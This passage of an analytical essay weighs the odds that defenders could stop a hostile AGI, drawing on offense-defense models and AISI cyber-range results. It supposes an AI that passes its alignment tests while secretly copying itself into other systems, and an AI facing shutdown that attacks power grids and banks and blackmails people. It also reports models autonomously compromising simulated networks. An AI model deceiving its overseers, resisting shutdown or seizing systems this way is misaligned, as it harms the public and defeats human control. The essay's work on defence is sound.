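| Physical attack | Depends on the case | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, lasers, stronger buildings |

These are judgements, not measurements. Barten and Martin call them speculative, and acknowledge that AI helped to write parts of their essay.

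The more fields in which a hostile AGI could win, the harder it is for defenders to stop it. Suppose it could take over by winning in any one of ten fields, and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of holding each. If the outcomes are independent, defenders have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of holding all ten. To raise that to 95 per cent, they would need about a 99.5 per cent chance in every field.

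This assumes that the attacker can try all ten fields. If it gets one attempt and can't tell which field is weak, it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, so the risk depends heavily on whether a failed attack exposes the AGI. The fields also may not be independent. If competent governments and good AI help in every field, the defences will tend to hold or fail together, and the chance of holding all ten could be as high as 95 per cent.

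Defenders can improve their odds within a field by using several layers of protection. If three independent layers each miss 30 per cent of attacks, only 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, get past all three. Barten and Martin imagine an AI that manages logistics and passes its alignment tests, but secretly starts copying itself into other companies' systems. Security software detects strange network traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power, and staff isolate the AI's servers in time. They succeed because the AI leaves traces long before it can do serious damage, but an AI that prepared a single decisive attack might leave fewer.

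### How the number of AGIs changes the risk

The risk also grows with the number of AGIs, as it did with the number of owners in Herd's scenario. If each AGI has an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one such attack that year is about 5 per cent with five AGIs (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 40 per cent with fifty (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

This assumes that each AGI's chance of attacking is independent of the others'. If all fifty were copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they might attack together or not at all. The yearly risk of an attack would then be only 1 per cent, but no sound AGI would be left to resist it.

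Deterrence would lower the 1 per cent by giving each AGI or its owner a reason not to attack. But it works badly on those with nothing to lose, such as an AI that expects its developer to shut it down. Barten and Martin imagine a "blitz" in which such an AI attacks power grids and banks, blackmails people and uses the chaos to gather resources.

Policing would stop some attacks after an AGI had begun them. If it stopped nine in ten attacks, the yearly risk from 50 AGIs would be about 5 per cent, the same as from five AGIs without policing. With 500 AGIs, it would have to stop 99 in 100 to keep the risk that low. Aligned AGIs could do much of the policing, so it might become more effective as AGI spread, but only against attacks that left the police time to act.

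### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

The balance between attackers and defenders can change without new weapons if both sides spend more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled this for invasions and cyberattacks. In their models, extra spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers only half of a border, so a wall twice as long is much more than twice as useful. France had not extended its main fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany avoided them by invading through Belgium.

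In their cyber model, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The number that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

A × (N − D) / N.

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

AI that finds flaws automatically moves both sides down the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect could favour either side, but that defenders would have a clear advantage if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Defenders would also benefit if both sides used similar tools and tended to find the same flaws. However, the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, while in practice many owners take weeks to install a repair and some never do.

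The same pattern should appear wherever defenders can make any one point safe and have the resources to do so at every point. Missile defence probably doesn't qualify, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they were dense enough to stop every missile. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every missile, about 9 per cent of the missiles get through. That is about one in a salvo of ten and 90 in a salvo of a thousand, so the damage grows when both sides spend more. Drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn, so a very large defensive swarm might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

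These models weaken Tyre's argument a little, because they suggest that defenders can sometimes close every gap in a field. Defenders would still have to do this in every field that could decide the outcome.

### Tests of AI attackers

Most of the evidence comes from software. The UK's AISI runs AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model did better and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower".

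Neither range had defenders or much defensive software. AISI then built Zero Energy with help from security specialists. It has three separate groups of Windows machines, protective software on each computer and no deliberate route in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of its research network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

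| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

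The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup mistake let them reach internal systems they should have had to break into, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off. Above all, no security team, human or AI, was watching and responding. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. It also thinks that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks unaided.

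These attacks are cheap in Tyre's terms, but AISI has not shown that they are quiet. Evidence from networks with some monitoring is limited. The consultancy Booz Allen tested several models against a defended network and scored them using the network's security logs and intrusion sensors. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also got past the defences of a real company.

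### What defenders did with the same models

Defenders got some of these models early. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it began a programme worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). The Decoder notes that Anthropic's partners also received the version that solved both of AISI's earlier ranges. By May, defenders were telling AISI that recent models had made them much better at finding flaws.

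AISI staff also tried this on their own systems, using several frontier models over two weeks to search a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several real faults, including a previously unnoticed one in their cloud setup that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses in a working system whose owners already take security seriously, though AISI's engineers still had to judge the findings and make the repairs.

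Models seem to be worse at running a defence alone. SecurityBrief reports a benchmark by Simbian, a security vendor, in which frontier models fell well short of defending systems on their own. Simbian has commercial reasons to publish such a result, but the difference is plausible. An attacker on a range has one clear goal and can tell when it has succeeded, while a defender has to pick out a few hostile actions from a huge number of ordinary ones without shutting down the business.

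Early access gives defenders a head start only until attackers get similar models. In AISI's tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber skills. The NCSC now cites a gap of 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Four months is plenty of time for an organisation that repairs flaws within hours, as the NCSC advises, but it does not help one that relies on old machines nobody can repair. The NCSC says those machines should come off the internet. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledges that none of this advice is new, so much of the weakness comes from organisations that have not followed it.

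### From software to biology and war

Defenders have one unusual advantage in software, because a company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. AI's speed at finding software flaws is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it could end an epidemic. It is also weak evidence of how easily an AI could start one, since a biological attack takes materials, laboratory work and probably human helpers. For the same reason, the $168 that it cost to break into Zero Energy can't be used to estimate the cost of producing a pathogen.

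Looking for cures one at a time is also a poor defence against pathogens, because so many are possible. The air filters and germ-killing lamps that Buterin favours work against many of them at once. If people installed enough of these, airborne diseases might follow Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which defence gains the advantage at high levels of investment. But installation would take years, and an attacker could strike before it was finished or choose a disease that doesn't spread through the air.

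Conventional war depends heavily on factories and stockpiles, which are hard to hide. A hostile AI would need time to build an army of drones, and governments start with far more weapons. The cyber results matter most for existing weapons, because an AI that seized control of them would not have to build its own. AISI's ranges imitate company networks, so results on them don't show whether a model could get into the systems that control nuclear missiles. But the results are a good reason to check how well those systems are isolated.

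### What more chips can and cannot do

A larger stock of chips helps most when defence consists of searching for something. In the earlier example of a system with 1,000 flaws, if defenders find 990 and an attacker with about a hundredth of their effort finds 10, the attacker will on average have found only 0.1 flaws that the defenders missed. If both sides do a tenth as much work, the defenders find 99 and the attacker finds one, and the average rises to 0.9. The ratio of chips is the same in both cases, but the defenders do better in the first because they do enough work to find nearly every flaw.

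More chips can also make up for some lack of ability. AISI found that models got further on its ranges when it let them do more computing, and that they were still improving at the largest budget it tried. But GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while the two newer models solved it in every run that finished. This is only one test, and Sol might have succeeded with a much bigger budget, but the result fits the idea that a modest difference in ability can outweigh a large difference in resources. If so, a big stock of chips running last year's AGI may be a poor defence against a better one.

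More computing power helps least when the delay is physical. For example, cases of a disease might double every five days while the response takes 100 days: 10 to design a vaccine and 90 to test, make and deliver it. Unlimited computing could save at most the 10 days of design, or two doublings, which would cut the number of cases to a quarter. Over the remaining 90 days, one case would still grow to about 260,000. To shorten those 90 days, governments would need spare factories, stockpiles and a plan for running trials quickly in place before the outbreak.

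Defenders could also try to keep chips away from the attacker. That would do little against an AGI that needed only one break-in or one weapon design, but it would slow down one that had to run thousands of copies, search for many flaws or earn a fortune before it could strike. A commenter on Tyre's essay suggests that a dominant friendly AGI might be able to wait until another system had shown itself to be hostile, as long as it stepped in before that system had the resources to do much harm. Limiting the hostile AGI's access to chips would probably give the friendly one more time to step in.
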